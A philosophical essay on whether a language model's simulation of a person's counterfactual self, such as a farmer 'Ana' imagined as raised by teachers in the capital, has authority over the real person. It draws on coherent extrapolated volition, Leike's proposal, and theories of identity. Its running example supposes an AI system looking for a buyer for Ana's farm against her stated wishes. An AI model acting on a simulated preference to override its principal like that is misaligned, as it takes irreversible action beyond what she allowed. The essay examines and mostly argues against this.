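# Whether a simulated counterfactual self's preferences have authority over the actual person

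## What would it mean for a simulated self to have authority?

A language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, can write in the voice of people who never existed, including the person someone would have become with other parents, another school or another country. It can generate a description of what this counterfactual self would want. The question is whether anyone should act on that description when dealing with the actual person.

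Suppose Ana left school at 15 and wants to keep the family farm. An AI system that helps manage her affairs simulates an Ana who grew up in the capital with teachers for parents. The simulated Ana would sell the farm and go to university, but the real Ana has never said she wants to do either. The system could start looking for a buyer, raise the matter with her, or disregard the simulation. Which of these is right depends on what kind of claim the simulated Ana's preferences have on the real Ana.

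### The other Ana and the model's Ana

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had gone differently, such as "if it had not rained, the hay would have dried." To judge one, people hold most of the world fixed, change the thing in question and work out what follows. This is easy for hay but much harder for a childhood, because "grew up in the capital with teachers for parents" leaves so much open. Ana's own parents might have trained as teachers and moved, or a couple of teachers might have adopted her, at birth or when she was nine, and each version would produce a somewhat different woman. The woman in the chosen version is the counterfactual self, the stated change to Ana's history is the altered background, and the living Ana, with her actual history and wishes, is the actual person.

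Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and then usually train it further to respond to requests. To simulate a counterfactual self, the operator (whoever chooses the model, the altered background and the question) writes a description before the question, such as "This is Ana. She grew up in the capital, and both her parents taught. Answer as she would." The operator can also add Ana's real letters to the description or train the model further on them. The simulated self is the text the model then produces to fit the description. The model relies on patterns in what other people have written, many of them city people with educated parents, and doesn't simulate a childhood for Ana.

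The simulated self is distinct from the counterfactual self and may have different preferences. Rewording the prompt may change the model's answer, but it doesn't change who Ana would have become. The model's Ana might sell because teachers' daughters in its training text mostly have no use for farms, when the counterfactual Ana might have found the city dull and bought land. A LessWrong commenter, replying to the post *Alignment: do what I would have wanted you to do*, raised a related worry about asking models for text that nobody can yet write. The commenter argued that existing online examples of such text are fabricated, so a good predictor will predict what a fabrication looks like. There is no writing by the counterfactual Ana for a model to learn from. How closely a model could still approximate her is partly a matter for experiment.

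### Growing up farther and growing up otherwise

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal we should give a machine far more intelligent than any human. The paper is a well-known source in AI for the idea that a machine should serve what people would want under better conditions, and not simply what they ask for. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense his volition, and finding it means imagining a Fred who knows where the diamond is.

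Under this proposal, the machine would act on humankind's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would act on these wishes wherever they agree.

Yudkowsky explains that clause as a point about company, though out of context it could seem to permit running Ana's simulation. He says the extrapolation should not show the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell, since people develop by dealing with one another. When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, he described upgrades to a mind that already exists: inserting new knowledge, having the person sit and think for a year, and seeing what she believes after growing up for fifty years. Arbital's later online encyclopedia article, *Coherent extrapolated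 volition (alignment target)*, does describe what people would want "counterfactually", but it extrapolates toward more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more insight into oneself with some added self-control. It does not include a different childhood among these changes. Its simplest case is a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade.

An Ana who grows up farther keeps her years on the farm and adds to them a course in accounting, a term at the university, and long arguments with neighbours who left. If she then decides to sell, she gives up something she knows. The Ana from the capital may lose very little by selling, because the altered background removed those years before anyone asked her about it.

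Growing up farther doesn't always leave a person nearer to where she started, though. Fifty years can change someone as much as another childhood would. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could say how to build a safe AI. Yudkowsky doubts that today's Fred would recognize the Freds who came out at the end, or that they would all write the same program. He uses "spread" for the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person and how firm the steps towards it were. At short distance, she agrees readily once someone explains the wish. At medium distance, she needs extended education and argument, after which the wish seems obvious. At long distance, she finds it incomprehensible.

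Ana's simulation has a lot of spread because many childhoods fit the description. As for distance, an altered background supplies no steps from Ana to the answer, though someone may find steps afterwards. Suppose the simulated Ana would sell because of a loan that the actual Ana has overlooked, and the actual Ana agrees as soon as she hears about it. Then selling was at short distance all along, and the capital and the teachers only provided an occasion to notice the loan.

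Some extrapolations are much smaller than Yudkowsky's. The LessWrong post *One-step hypothetical preferences* considers how a person would react to a brief intervention, such as a friend's question or an email, that raises something she had not considered. One of its examples is whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. An AI could not ask anyone all such questions, so it would estimate the reactions. The interventions are short so that the AI has little chance to change the person's values while learning them. For Ana, the question might be whether she would lease the land to a neighbour for three years and study in the meantime. According to the post, the answers will depend on phrasing and timing and will sometimes contradict each other. This is a weakness, but the answers are estimates of what Ana would say as she is, and somebody can check them by asking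 her.

### Leike's proposal

Large language models made a rough version of the idea look buildable. In March 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, published "A proposal for importing society's values" in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Its subtitle is "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". The proposal concerns what a whole society wants from its AI systems, and Leike sets aside the separate problem of fitting an AI to one person.

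Leike (2023), in *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, the same essay in Korean translation, starts from a problem of scale. Chatbots face millions of questions that turn on values, technology companies mostly settle them alone, and a representative citizens' panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run. His remedy has four steps:

1. Collect questions on which informed people disagree because they care about different things.
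2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, and record what they say and decide.
3. Train a model to imitate each participant, given a description of that participant.
4. For a new question, let copies of the model with different descriptions deliberate, and combine the results.

The description is a page or two about whatever may have shaped the participant's views, such as upbringing, political leanings, firm moral convictions and formative experiences. Leike prefers this to demographic labels because people within one demographic group often disagree. An operator can also write such a description for a person who does not exist. Leike's example is an Asian trans man who was born in Sweden in the 1950s and likes books by the science-fiction writer Greg Egan.

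This is technically very close to what Ana's system does, but the purpose is quite different. Leike wants a cheap approximation to the judgement of people now alive, with humans still taking part in important decisions. He points out that one can properly check the simulation only where the background belongs to a real person who could sit on a real panel. The Ana from the capital does not exist, so her simulation cannot be checked this way. Leike would also like simulated people to deliberate more intelligently without changing their values, and he sees a difficulty in that people who get more education tend to change theirs. The whole purpose of Ana's simulation is to produce that change. Coherent extrapolated volition would require simulated people to revise their views over time. Leike would instead wait until living people change their minds and then record new deliberations, accepting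 that moral progress would go no faster than they do.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Leike, then, proposes giving someone's counterfactual self a say over her actual self. Anyone who proposes this needs a further argument, and it helps to clarify first what that argument should establish.

### Evidential, constitutive and directive authority

A preference has evidential authority over Ana if it is a reason to believe something about what is good for her. Suppose most people with her talents who try both lives are happier studying, and the simulated Ana's answer reflects this. Then the answer is some reason to think that Ana would do well at university. A weather forecast has authority in the same modest sense, as a reason to believe something about tomorrow's weather.

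Constitutive authority is stronger. If the counterfactual Ana's preference had it, selling would be good for Ana because the counterfactual Ana prefers it, and there would be no further fact for that preference to get wrong. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* is a theory of this general kind. It holds that "What is right?", so far as it means anything, is a question about the result of extrapolating "our current decision-making process" in directions such as knowing more and weighing more arguments. The word "current" limits how far the theory applies to Ana's system, because the extrapolation would start from Ana's present way of deciding, not from that of an Ana in the capital. In any case, only the counterfactual self could have constitutive authority. Hardly anyone would hold that a model makes selling good for Ana by printing the word "sell"; its output could at most indicate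 what the counterfactual self prefers.

A preference has directive authority if it permits or requires other people to treat Ana in a certain way, as her own consent or refusal would. For example, if she tells an estate agent that the farm is not for sale, the agent may not sell it.

Ana can be badly wrong about the farm's prospects when she says this. Her refusal is then poor evidence about what is good for her, and it doesn't make keeping the farm good for her, but it has directive authority because it still binds the agent. A cousin's success after going to university late has only evidential authority, because it gives Ana a reason to believe something about her own chances but gives no one permission to do anything. Now suppose that the counterfactual Ana's preference determines what is good for the actual Ana, and that selling is therefore best for her. The sale still requires her signature.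 If the simulation is also a bad one, its answer is no guide to that preference.

People easily confuse these senses, and Yudkowsky's essay contains something close to all of them. He writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and call it the right answer, which sounds constitutive. But when a reader asks what happens if someone disagrees with the extrapolated volition, he replies that it "has no moral authority" and that he has no obligation to move his opinions towards it. For everyday help, he says nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because human extrapolation is unreliable and the urge to run other people's lives for their own good is strong. He adds that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

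Yudkowsky does allow exceptions. Society recognizes a dangerous one for parents and children, and a superintelligent machine calls for different precautions. It might favor a person's extrapolated wish over a present wish that their future self would look back on with horror. Ana's system does not obviously qualify for this exception. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that might work from a complete readout of someone's brain, while hers has a prompt and perhaps some letters, so his reason for restraint among friends seems to apply to it too. He also suggested that as distance and spread grow, an extrapolation should lose its force as a reason to act sooner than it loses its force as a warning. Later in the essay he made this an optional rule rather than part of the core design, but the idea is sensible, and "sell the farm" is a reason to do something that Ana could not easily undo.

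### The simplest argument

Someone who thinks that the system may act on the simulated answer could argue as follows.

1. The simulated self's answer matches what the counterfactual self would prefer.
2. The counterfactual self is Ana.
3. A person's own preferences have authority over how others treat her.

Therefore the simulated preference for selling has authority over how others treat Ana.

The argument concludes that the simulated self has directive authority. It is attractive because it appears to avoid paternalism. A defender can say that the system is not imposing a stranger's values on Ana, only doing what she wants in a simulated life where she had the chance to want it.

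There is room to doubt whether a model's answer would match, and whether a woman with that childhood would be numerically identical with Ana, meaning the same individual, however different in character. Even if both are granted, the argument has a gap, because premise 3 is ambiguous. If "a person's own preferences" means the preferences she in fact has, the premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because the wish to sell is not among them. If it means the preferences she has in any life she could have led, the conclusion follows, but the premise is very hard to believe. Ana could also have grown up in a convent, in a fishing port or on an army base. Those Anas would want different things, and if each of them had authority over how Ana is treated, the system would have to meet incompatible demands, such as selling the farm, keeping it and giving it to the Church.

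Even within a single life, being the same person is not enough to give a wish authority. Ana may have wanted to fill the barn with ponies when she was six, but that wish gives nobody permission to buy ponies now. Some past wishes keep their force, such as those in a will, because Ana signed it in her actual life and has not revoked it. The Ana from the capital has not signed anything that would give her wishes the same force.

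A defender can reply that the convent and the fishing port are irrelevant, since the life with the teachers is the better one to judge from. This may be right, but the argument then rests on the quality of the upbringing, and it no longer matters much whether the woman who had it is Ana, since an adviser need not be the person she advises. Several philosophical theories roughly identify a person's good with what a well-informed adviser would want for her. If one of them is true, and if growing up among teachers makes for the right kind of adviser, the preference for selling could have constitutive authority. If schooling only tends to improve judgement, the preference could still have evidential authority.

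The disagreement might also count as evidence even if we don't assume that the capital is a better place to grow up. Ana may come to suspect that she wants the farm only because she happened to start life there. Learning that someone with her abilities and temperament would choose differently after starting elsewhere could reasonably lower her confidence. A twin sister who grew up in the capital would give her the same reason for doubt, even though a twin is another person.

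Consent is one possible source of directive authority, which the system would need before putting the land on the market. When a patient is unconscious, doctors ask what she would have agreed to, and a relative may answer for her despite being a different person. Perhaps a counterfactual self could speak for Ana in a similar way. One difficulty is that the relative speaks because the patient cannot, while Ana can speak for herself and wants to keep the farm.

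## Would someone who had grown up differently be the same person?

The simplest argument assumed that the woman from the capital is Ana. The prompt uses the name Ana for her, and her friends would too, but sharing a name doesn't make her the same person. Kripke makes this point in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, with the planet Venus, also called Hesperus. People in another history might have given the name "Hesperus" to a different planet. Kripke argues that their planet still wouldn't be Hesperus, because we describe that history in our own language, in which "Hesperus" refers to Venus. Likewise, a teachers' daughter whom everyone in the capital calls Ana could be a different person with the same name.

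Whether she is a stranger is a question about personal identity, and McMahan's *It Might Have Been!* separates two such questions. Identity over time concerns what it takes for someone who already exists to go on existing, as Ana has since she was a six-year-old who wanted ponies. Identity across possible lives concerns whether that individual could have lived, or come to exist at all, under other conditions. Philosophers usually call this identity "across possible worlds", where a possible world is a complete way history could have gone.

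A growing brain, memories, and gradually changing habits form a continuous history connecting Ana with the six-year-old. But nothing passes between Ana's life on the farm and the other woman's life in the capital after they diverge, so neither woman remembers what happened to the other from then on. Theories that explain identity over time by memory, or by the survival of a brain, are therefore little help in deciding whether the two women are the same person.

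### Three childhoods in the capital

"She grew up in the capital, and both her parents taught" fits at least three histories:

- The move: when Ana is six, her parents give up the farm, take her to the capital and become teachers.
- The adoption: Ana's actual parents have her, and two teachers from the capital adopt her at birth.
- The other birth: two teachers in the capital conceive a daughter and name her Ana, while the farmers never have a child.

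Leibniz would have said that none of these girls is Ana, because he held that each possible individual exists in only one possible world. Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, infers from this that none of us could have existed if anything had gone otherwise, since the least difference in events makes a different world. When someone complains that God should have given him more strength against temptation, Leibniz answers that in that case "you would not be you". By this standard, a woman whose life differed from Ana's only in the coat she put on this morning would not be Ana either.

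If Leibniz was right, the simplest argument fails, but so does nearly everything people say about what they could have done. Adams finds the view quite implausible. He also points out the odd result that if Ana's existence is good for her, every misfortune in history has benefited her, because she could not have existed without it.

Kripke's own view is much more permissive. He finds it easy to imagine the Queen's life going differently after it began, but much harder to imagine her having different parents, because "anything coming from a different origin would not be this object". He thinks the same of a table and the block of wood it came from. This view, called origin essentialism, concerns biology rather than upbringing. *On the Non-Necessity of Origin* uses "parents" in this context to mean the people whose bodies supplied the sperm and the egg. So the girl who moves at six and the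 girl the teachers adopt are both Ana, but the teachers' biological daughter is someone else. Maung (2020) lists some everyday thoughts that origin essentialism rules out, such as "if I had been conceived by other parents" and "if I had been born a generation earlier".

The thought about being born earlier shows how easily a description meant for Ana can fit someone else without anyone noticing. Suppose her parents had trained as teachers and moved to the capital two years before she was conceived. Their daughter would grow up in the right city, but she would almost certainly come from a different egg and sperm. Adams says that without the First World War his own parents would probably never have married, and that chance events great and small affect "which gametes find each other". A description that mentions teachers for parents but leaves out the date could fit either Ana or a different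 daughter of the same parents.

In *How Might I Have Been?*, Cooper raises difficulties for origin essentialism by asking what about a person's origin has to stay the same. If it is the physical matter, a man could have had a different child by eating a different burger, because the particles in his sperm come from his food. If it is the genes, considered as a set of instructions, it is unclear why they should matter so much when the mother's food and bacteria also shape the child. Having the same genes also cannot be enough to make someone the same person, since identical twins have the same genes.

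Cooper's main objection is the problem of tolerance. Surely Ana would still have been Ana if one atom in the original egg had been different. A second atom should not matter either, nor a third. But identity is transitive, which means that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. After enough of these changes, we reach a girl whose origin has nothing in common with Ana's, but who must still be Ana if no single change made her a different person. An origin essentialist could avoid this by refusing to allow even one different atom, but that is hard to believe. She could also treat the problem as a version of the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and hope that a solution to that puzzle will work here too.

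Cooper concludes that origin essentialism is false. If so, and if no other essential property takes the place of origin, Ana could have been almost anyone. She and a neighbour could even have swapped all their properties, leaving a world that differs from ours only in which woman is which. The teachers' own daughter might then be Ana, though nothing about her would show it.

These difficulties matter less for Ana's case than for the general theory. The move and the adoption don't change her origin, and the other birth changes it completely. The difficulties arise when only a few atoms or genes differ, and few operators would write a prompt about such a case.

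### Resemblance instead of identity

David Lewis's counterpart theory avoids the problem of tolerance by giving up identity across possible worlds. As Cooper explains it, each actual individual exists only in the actual world, and her counterparts are the individuals in other worlds who resemble her. "Ana might have had ginger hair" is true because Ana has a ginger-haired counterpart in some possible world. Resemblance isn't transitive, so a long series of small changes can end with someone who is not Ana's counterpart.

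People can resemble each other in different respects, so the answer for each childhood depends on which respects count. The adopted girl is as close a counterpart to Ana as possible in origin, but her character might be less like Ana's than that of some farmer's daughter on the other side of the world. Cooper uses counterpart theory to make sense of the claim that being Deaf, gay or Black can be essential to who someone is, and connects it with Harry Frankfurt's account of identity, which rests on what a person cares about. If farming is that central to who Ana is, a woman from the capital who feels nothing for land may not be her counterpart in the respect that matters, even if she came from the same egg and sperm.

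| View | Moves at six | Adopted at birth | Other parents conceive her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz: any difference makes another individual | Not Ana | Not Ana | Not Ana |
| Kripke: origin is essential | Ana | Ana | Not Ana |
| Lewis: others can only resemble her | A counterpart, probably a close one | A counterpart by origin, perhaps not by character | A counterpart only if origin doesn't count |

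The premise that the woman from the capital is Ana is strictly false throughout the last row. A defender of the simplest argument could say instead that she is Ana's counterpart. But then the next premise, that a person's own preferences have authority over how others treat her, would also have to cover the preferences of people who resemble her, and it is much less obvious that those have any authority.

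### The non-identity problem

Leibniz also made a more modest point that doesn't depend on his extreme view. He imagined a nobleman's son who resents his father for marrying a commoner. The son forgets that a different marriage would have produced a different child, and that he would never have existed.

Adams applies the same reasoning to public policy. Suppose that we use up the earth's oil and coal and leave none for the people of 2140. An energy policy affects where people travel, whom they marry and when they conceive, so after a few decades almost no one born under one policy would have been born under another. If the people of 2140 have lives worth living, it is hard to see how we have injured them, because if we had conserved fuel, other people would have been born instead. This is known as the non-identity problem. A choice that determines who comes to exist cannot be worse for the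 person it produces, if her life is worth living, yet it may still seem wrong. Adams thinks that squandering the fuel would be wrong anyway, chiefly because of the kind of society it would lead to. He credits much of his understanding of the issue to unpublished ideas of Derek Parfit, who discussed the problem at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

On Kripke's view of origins, the problem affects only the last of the three childhoods. Suppose someone points to the teachers' own daughter, who is happy and well educated, and concludes that growing up on the farm was bad for Ana. This doesn't follow, because Ana is not in that history, and a different woman doing well doesn't show that Ana missed anything. If Ana had moved or been adopted, she would have had the other childhood herself, so it makes sense to ask whether it would have been better for her.

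Using a person's name makes it easy to overlook that the history being described may not include them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* includes Kripke's remark that in "suppose Hitler had never been born", "Hitler" still refers to Hitler, who would not exist in the situation described. Similarly, a prompt that gives Ana other biological parents uses her name to describe a history without her, whatever a model then writes.

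Parfit doubted that it makes a moral difference whether the same person exists in both outcomes. In his best-known case, as McMahan retells it, there is money for only one of two medical programmes, each of which would prevent a condition that causes intermittent pain throughout life. Pregnancy Testing would find the condition in 1,000 pregnant women a year, whose doctors could then treat it, sparing 1,000 children the pain. Preconception Testing would find it in 1,000 women before they conceive. They would wait a few months for treatment and then have different children from those they would otherwise have had, and these children would also live without the pain. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, even though cancelling Pregnancy Testing would be worse for particular children and cancelling Preconception Testing would be worse for nobody.

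McMahan shares the judgement but doesn't think it proves that an outcome's being worse for someone never matters. He thinks the case is special because the treatment comes so early. A child who grows up with the pain will have her own friends, tastes and projects, most of which she wouldn't have had without it. She may never have a self-interested reason to wish she had lived the other life, even though it would have been her own. If McMahan is right, whether the person in the other life is the same person may not settle much.

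### What matters across possible lives

Parfit argued that what matters over time is psychological continuity, which comes in degrees, rather than identity. Suppose that surgeons separate the two halves of your brain and transplant each into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have your memories and character. They cannot both be you, since they are two people, but each seems to have most of what you cared about in surviving. McMahan agrees, but thinks the continuity must also depend on the relevant parts of the brain continuing to exist. In his view, the strength of your present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and how closely you are connected to the future self who would receive it.

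McMahan argues that something similar is true across possible lives. In the example, a young philosopher applies for jobs in two departments. She prefers the more prestigious one, and McMahan stipulates that her life there would be better. It turns her down, so she takes the other job, and for a while she regrets the life she missed. Then she falls in love with a colleague and they have a child. She can still see that the other life would have been better, but she no longer wishes she had lived it, and may well be glad that she didn't. The facts about the other life and the identity of the person in it are the same as before.

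The argument is that if identity were what matters across possible lives, it would always be rational for the philosopher to regret missing a better life that she could have had. The life in the prestigious department is such a life, but after some years it is rational for her not to regret missing it, so identity is not what matters. McMahan allows that identity, though at most part of what matters, may be necessary for self-interested attitudes towards another life. The philosopher could hardly regret, for her own sake, missing a life that only somebody else could have had.

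McMahan identifies two main elements of what does matter:

1. How much the other life contains of what the person actually, and justifiably, cares about. The philosopher's child would not exist in the better life. She would have cared about other things there, but she doesn't care about them now.
2. How similar she would have been in that life, in character, beliefs, values and desires. After enough years apart, she might hardly recognize the woman who bears her name in the other department.

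The second element depends entirely on similarity, because no memories or brain processes connect the two lives after they diverge. McMahan calls this view the time-relative account of what matters across possible lives, because the attitudes it makes rational change as a life goes on. The rival view, which he calls the life comparative account, is that it is always rational to regret missing the best life one could have had.

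The account gives its most striking results when the two lives diverge very early. McMahan imagines a girl whose injury before birth deprives her of the dexterity that would have made her a concert pianist. She never wants to play the piano, so the injury frustrates no ambition to play, and she becomes a successful philosophy professor. McMahan asks us to suppose that the pianist's life would have been better. The professor has some interests that anyone would have in any life, such as avoiding suffering, which McMahan calls generic. But most of her interests are distinctive, because they concern her particular husband, child and work. Without the injury, she would probably never have met her husband. There may be no time in her life when it would be rational, out of self-interest, for her to wish she had been the pianist.

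If Ana had moved at six, she would still have the same parents and a few years of farm life behind her, but not her later friendships or anything she has since done with the land. If the teachers had adopted her at birth, she would have almost nothing of what she now cares about, and her whole upbringing would have been different. Much the same is true of the teachers' own daughter. On both of McMahan's elements, the adopted girl is closer to the teachers' daughter than to the girl who moved, but on Kripke's view, of the two, only the adopted girl is Ana. McMahan says that calling someone "a different person" is close to literally true when the lives diverge at or before birth.

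McMahan's essay is an unfinished draft that ends in notes, and his University of Oxford page doesn't list it among his publications. He published part of the argument in "The Lucretian Argument" (2006), which is about why people who fear death don't regret that they weren't born earlier. An earlier birth might have given McMahan a longer and better life, but one with virtually nothing in it that he now cares about.

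David Velleman goes further in *Persons in Prospect*. As McMahan reports his view, once a life has diverged from an alternative, one can't have self-concern for the person in the alternative, and it is irrational to regret what might have been. Ana therefore can't have self-concern for the woman in the capital, however late their lives parted. McMahan finds this hard to accept and raises a good objection. Suppose I make a choice that leaves me slightly better off, when another would have left me much better off. If Velleman is right, I can't rationally regret missing the better outcome even a moment later, before I have formed any new attachments. McMahan's account can explain why regret makes sense at first but not later.

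### Helen Keller's other life

Adams made much the same point in 1979 with a real example, Helen Keller, in an essay on why God might permit evil. A fever left Keller blind and deaf at 19 months, and she was miserable until a teacher began teaching her a sign language by touch when she was almost seven. She went on to learn several languages, graduate from a distinguished college and become famous. Adams thinks her life was happy and satisfying.

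Adams thinks the adult Keller could not reasonably have wished, for her own sake, that the fever had never made her blind and deaf, even if her life would have been happier. After the age of 19 months, no day of that other life would have been very like any day of the life she had. Her skills, her projects and probably much of her character developed around her blindness and deafness. Never having been blind or deaf, Adams writes, would have been "very like her never having existed". When people care about themselves, they reasonably care about their projects, friendships and history as well as about being the same individual.

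Adams says that a possible life has no "self-interest relation" to someone's actual life if it contains so little of what she cares about that it shouldn't matter to her that it could have been hers. The relation is weaker the earlier the two lives diverge, at least up to some point in adulthood, and it tends to weaken as time passes after they diverge. A life that diverged from Helen Keller's at 19 months has no such relation to the life she led as an adult, but lives that diverge in adolescence or later are bound to have some.

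An altered background can therefore preserve identity and still be a poor choice for a simulation. If Ana had stayed at school past 15 but otherwise had the same childhood, she would share with the actual Ana the years in which she learned to farm, and the family and neighbours of those years. Her life would be more relevant to the actual Ana's interests than the adopted girl's would, although both girls would be Ana. The simulation in the original example leaves all of this out because it places Ana's whole upbringing in the capital.

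### From regret to authority

McMahan and Adams are writing about what people may reasonably feel, for their own sake, about lives they didn't have, while the simplest argument is about how other people may treat Ana. So even if Ana has no reason to regret missing life in the capital, it doesn't follow that the woman who lived it has no say.

If Ana were unhappy on the farm, with no friends nearby and little that she cared about, she might often wish that her parents had moved when she was six, and that regret might be rational. But if she still refused to sell, perhaps because the thought of leaving frightened her, the estate agent would have to respect her refusal just as much as if she were happy there.

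McMahan's argument does weaken the simplest argument in a different way. The simulation was appealing partly because it seemed to show Ana's own wishes. If being the same person isn't enough even to make it rational for Ana to regret missing the other life, it probably isn't enough to let the other woman's wishes override hers. This is only a reason for doubt, because directive authority doesn't always depend on self-interest. A judge, for example, can have authority over how other people treat Ana without sharing any of her attachments.

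One could try to fill the gap with a principle about who has to live with a decision. If the system sells the farm, Ana will lose it, while the woman from the capital will lose nothing, because she has no farm and her life isn't actual. Plausibly, this gives Ana the better claim to decide. But that principle is about authority, and McMahan's account of regret doesn't provide it.

McMahan's account doesn't always favour Ana's present plans either. He thinks it is generally rational for a person to choose the better of two futures, except where she would be only weakly connected to herself in the better one, or where it would contain much less of what she now cares about. After three years at university, Ana would still be closely connected to the woman she is today. If those years would also improve her life, she might have good reason to go, especially if she could lease the farm out and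 come back to it. Selling it would be different, because she would lose something she cares about now.

### Being glad of a worse life

People often become attached to whatever life they get, even one in which they have lost something important. If Ana's love of the farm has reconciled her to missing an education, a critic could say that her contentment only hides the loss. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) helps to sort out what is right about this criticism. It starts with someone who is choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She thinks that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. This looks like good reasoning. But suppose that two parents can choose an implant that would enable their deaf baby, Stevie, to hear. They know deaf adults who are happy, whose character and friendships deafness has shaped, and who don't wish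 that a doctor had cured them in infancy. The parents predict that if they refuse the implant, they will love the man Stevie becomes and be glad of their choice. Harman thinks that they would be wrong to conclude that they should refuse it.

The reasoning relies on something like the principle that if you reasonably expect to reasonably prefer something later, when you will be no worse at judging, you should prefer it now. Harman argues that this is false because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, which changes over time. The parents of a deaf man of twenty love him as he is, so they can reasonably prefer that he became that man, even if the alternative would have been better in every way they should care about. The parents of a baby don't yet love the man he could become, so they don't yet have this reason to share the preference. Similarly, a fourteen-year-old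 who has a child may later be reasonably glad that she did, but it doesn't follow that having a child at fourteen is a good idea.

Harman assumes that it is considerably worse to be deaf than to hear, and she acknowledges that this is controversial. To reject the principle, she needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving Stevie deaf. Her further claim, that people can reasonably prefer a much worse outcome, does depend on the assumption that being deaf is considerably worse.

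She still thinks that expecting to be glad about a choice is usually a reason to believe it is right. But some facts defeat that reason, and two of them apply directly here. The gladness would come from love for and attachment to someone, and from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. These are very close to McMahan's two elements. The features that make it rational for Ana not to regret missing the other life also make her lack of regret poor evidence that the other life was no better.

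McMahan can accept this, because he assumes that the philosopher's actual life was worse than the one she missed. He distinguishes two senses in which something can be worse for a person. It can give her a less good life overall, or it can give her a self-interested reason to wish that it had not happened. Ana's education may have been worse for her in the first sense but not the second. McMahan also thinks that there is a strong moral reason not to injure a fetus, even if the person who grows up will never have reason to regret the injury. So on his account, the fact that Ana is happy now doesn't excuse anyone who kept her out of school.

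Harman also doesn't think that attachment makes people irrational. She thinks a deaf person's gladness can be perfectly reasonable, whereas others consider it misguided because they see it as an adaptive preference, one shaped by having few or bad options. The mistake, in her view, is using that gladness to settle a decision about someone whom that life has not yet shaped. If Ana's six-year-old niece could go to a good school in the capital, Ana's contentment would be a poor argument for keeping her on the farm. But Ana herself is already attached to the farm, and the question is what to make of that attachment now. Adams similarly says that what a person can reasonably prefer looking back has some relevance, but that what was preferable beforehand generally matters most in judging an action.

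Harman's warning also applies to the case for selling. The system might reason that it should go ahead with the sale because Ana will be glad once she has settled in the city. Harman discusses an argument of this kind, in which someone who likes being lazy and challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves. This person expects the army to make her tough and respectful, and to make her value those traits. Harman denies that this is a good reason to join, though she admits the mistake is less obvious than in her other cases. Ana might likewise come to approve of the city because the sale had changed her.

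The woman from the capital has attachments too. She may love her city friends and find it impossible to identify with a farmer who left school at 15. If that is why she is glad she grew up in the capital, her gladness is no better evidence than Ana's about which life is better. Her preference for selling the farm might still deserve more weight than Ana's wish to keep it, but only if her upbringing taught her something about what is good for Ana that Ana has missed.

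## Does a better upbringing give the better view of a person's good?

In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full and vivid knowledge of his body and circumstances and no mistakes in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and for Railton that is roughly what it means for clear fluids to be good for Lonnie.

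Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser or full-information theory. If it is true, a preference that nobody actually has can have constitutive authority, because Lonnie-Plus's preference is part of what makes clear fluids good for Lonnie. A defender of Ana's simulation could say that the woman from the capital is Ana-Plus.

### What the adviser wants for Ana

A fully informed Ana wouldn't sign up for a bookkeeping course, because she would already know bookkeeping. If Ana's good were whatever this fully informed adviser wanted for herself, the course would do Ana no good, which is plainly wrong. Railton avoids this by asking what the adviser would want her actual, less informed self to want. The adviser then has to choose for someone with Ana's debts, skills, habits and gaps in knowledge.

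Ana's system instead asked what the simulated Ana would do with the farm, and she answered for herself. Selling suits her because she has the school certificates that a university requires, her friends live in the city, and she has never known the pride of delivering a lamb in the middle of the night. The operator can fix the question by changing a line of the prompt to ask what she would want for a woman of Ana's age who left school at 15 and has worked the land ever since. She might well say that this woman should keep the farm and take evening classes.

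The harder problem is who is answering. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with added knowledge. On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie, such as how much water he has lost and how his stomach handles milk, explain Lonnie-Plus's advice. The corresponding facts about Ana include what she enjoys and what she would miss, and many of these come from the upbringing that the altered background removes.

### Is another childhood an idealization?

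Idealizing a preference means replacing it with the one the person would have under better conditions. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) describes the usual conditions as rationality and full information. In its example, Ahmed wants to catch a seven o'clock train and believes he has to leave the house at six. He would rather stay home longer, and leaving at half past six would get him there in time. His preference for leaving at six is defective by his own standards, so a theory that bases well-being on preferences shouldn't imply that leaving at six is better for him.

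They also note a disagreement among theorists. Some require the idealized preferences to agree with the person's actual fundamental values. Others let those values change, as long as the new preferences are the ones she would have if someone idealized her in the relevant way. The stricter theorists would reject the woman from the capital, assuming that her fundamental values differ from Ana's. The more permissive ones wouldn't accept her either, because they allow values to change only as a result of idealizing. She cares about books because she grew up among them, not because someone with Ana's values learned something and changed her mind.

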